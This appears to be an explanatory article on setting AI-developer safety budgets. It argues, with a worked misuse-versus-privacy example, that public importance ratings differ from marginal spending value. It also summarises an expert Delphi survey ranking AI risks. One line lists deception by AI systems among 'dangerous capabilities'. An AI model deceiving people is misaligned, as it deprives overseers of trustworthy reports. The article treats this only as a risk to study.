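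Quadratic voting could have replaced CoVal's ratings, since it also lets people vote against a criterion. With 100 credits, someone could cast at most four votes on every one of a prompt's six criteria, so casting more on one would mean casting fewer on others. People would also have to allocate credits again for each of up to 20 prompts. OpenAI could have reduced the effort by using quadratic voting only for prompts where the ratings showed strong disagreement.

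### Why importance shares are not budget shares

A developer setting a safety budget needs more information than any of these ballots can provide. The best use of the next dollar depends on how important a risk is and how much that dollar would reduce it:

value of the next dollar = importance of the risk × reduction in the risk from that dollar

Existing funding matters because the first projects to get money are usually the most effective. Suppose the public gives misuse prevention 60 points and privacy 40. A company already spends $9 million a year on misuse prevention and $1 million on privacy, and has another $1 million to allocate. To represent diminishing returns, let the benefit be the importance of the risk multiplied by the square root of the spending in millions, so that four times the money brings twice the benefit.

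| | Misuse prevention | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 60 | 40 |
| Current spending | $9 million | $1 million |
| Current benefit | 180 | 40 |
| Benefit with another $1 million | 189.7 | 56.6 |
| Gain | 9.7 | 16.6 |

The extra million should go to privacy, although the public considers misuse more important. But if privacy spending were only half as effective, its gain would be 8.3, and the company should spend the million on misuse prevention instead, even though the public's answers would be the same.

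Copying the public's shares can even reduce the total benefit. If the company divided the whole $11 million 60–40, it would spend $6.6 million on misuse prevention and $4.4 million on privacy. If privacy spending is half as effective, the total benefit would fall from 200 to 196, even though the budget had grown by $1 million.

The best budget split matches the split in importance only under special conditions. If two risks have importance shares of 60 and 40, a 60–40 budget is best when every doubling of spending on a risk adds a benefit proportional to its importance. A company can't assume that its projects follow this pattern. It should also count money from governments and other companies, since a risk it neglects may already have plenty of funding elsewhere.

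Survey wording can also lead a developer to count the same reason twice. This happens if people give privacy few points because they think companies already protect it well, and the developer then reduces privacy's share further because it already has funding. It would be better to describe a specific harm and ask how important it is to prevent, then get estimates of cost and effectiveness from people who know the projects.

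None of these exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI set a safety budget. Huang and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover a company's organizational or governance decisions, and OpenAI mentioned no change in spending in its response to the 2023 survey on AI risks. A closer precedent comes from cities such as Aarau, where residents voted on projects with known costs and the city funded the winners.

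### What experts consider most dangerous

Experts can supply some of the missing information, but the largest recent survey of them asked mainly about danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025.

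For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. An expert who gave "catastrophic" 20 points was estimating a 20% chance of, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. The format resembles a constant-sum ballot, but the points did not measure how the expert would weigh one risk against another.

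Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The table shows the top five risks on each measure. Severity is for a scenario in which companies and governments take no additional action.

| Place | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Share naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities: 3.49 | Weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8% |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics: 3.49 | Power centralization: 23.5% |
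| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks: 3.49 | Disinformation and influence: 22.1% |
| 4 | Power centralization: 3.47 | Loss of consensus reality: 21.6% |
| 5 | False information: 3.44 | Dangerous capabilities: 21.6% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse or from the AI system itself. "Competitive dynamics" refers to races between developers or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems. The top five severity scores are so close that their order means little.

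Members of the public have put different concerns first than experts have. The top statement in the 2023 risk survey was about people understanding AI and not relying on it too much, but overreliance ranked 20th of 24 in the experts' severity ratings. Protecting personal data came third in Just Capital's survey of Americans, but privacy wasn't among the experts' top five on either measure.

The 2023 survey asked people what they wanted to make sure of, while the experts estimated the severity of harm over five years. Because the questions differed, the results don't show that the public is wrong about the danger or that experts don't care about everyday harms. A common but moderate harm could reasonably rank high on the first question and low on the second. Even within the expert panel, overreliance rose from 20th place to 8th when the question changed from severity to top concerns. Some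 of that difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only in their own fields but could choose their top concerns from the whole list.

The experts may also overestimate extreme risks. Some volunteered for the study, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Still, the panel provides detailed judgments of unfamiliar risks from people who have studied them, which a public ballot can't provide.

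In the part of the study closest to a budget question, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to imagine that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points, to 7%, and the chance from dangerous capabilities fell by a similar amount, to 12%. But the experts didn't estimate what these efforts would cost, and each may have imagined a different set of policies. Saeri and colleagues describe their ranking as one of perceived danger, not a cost-benefit analysis. A developer would still need to estimate how much a particular project would reduce a risk and what it would cost.
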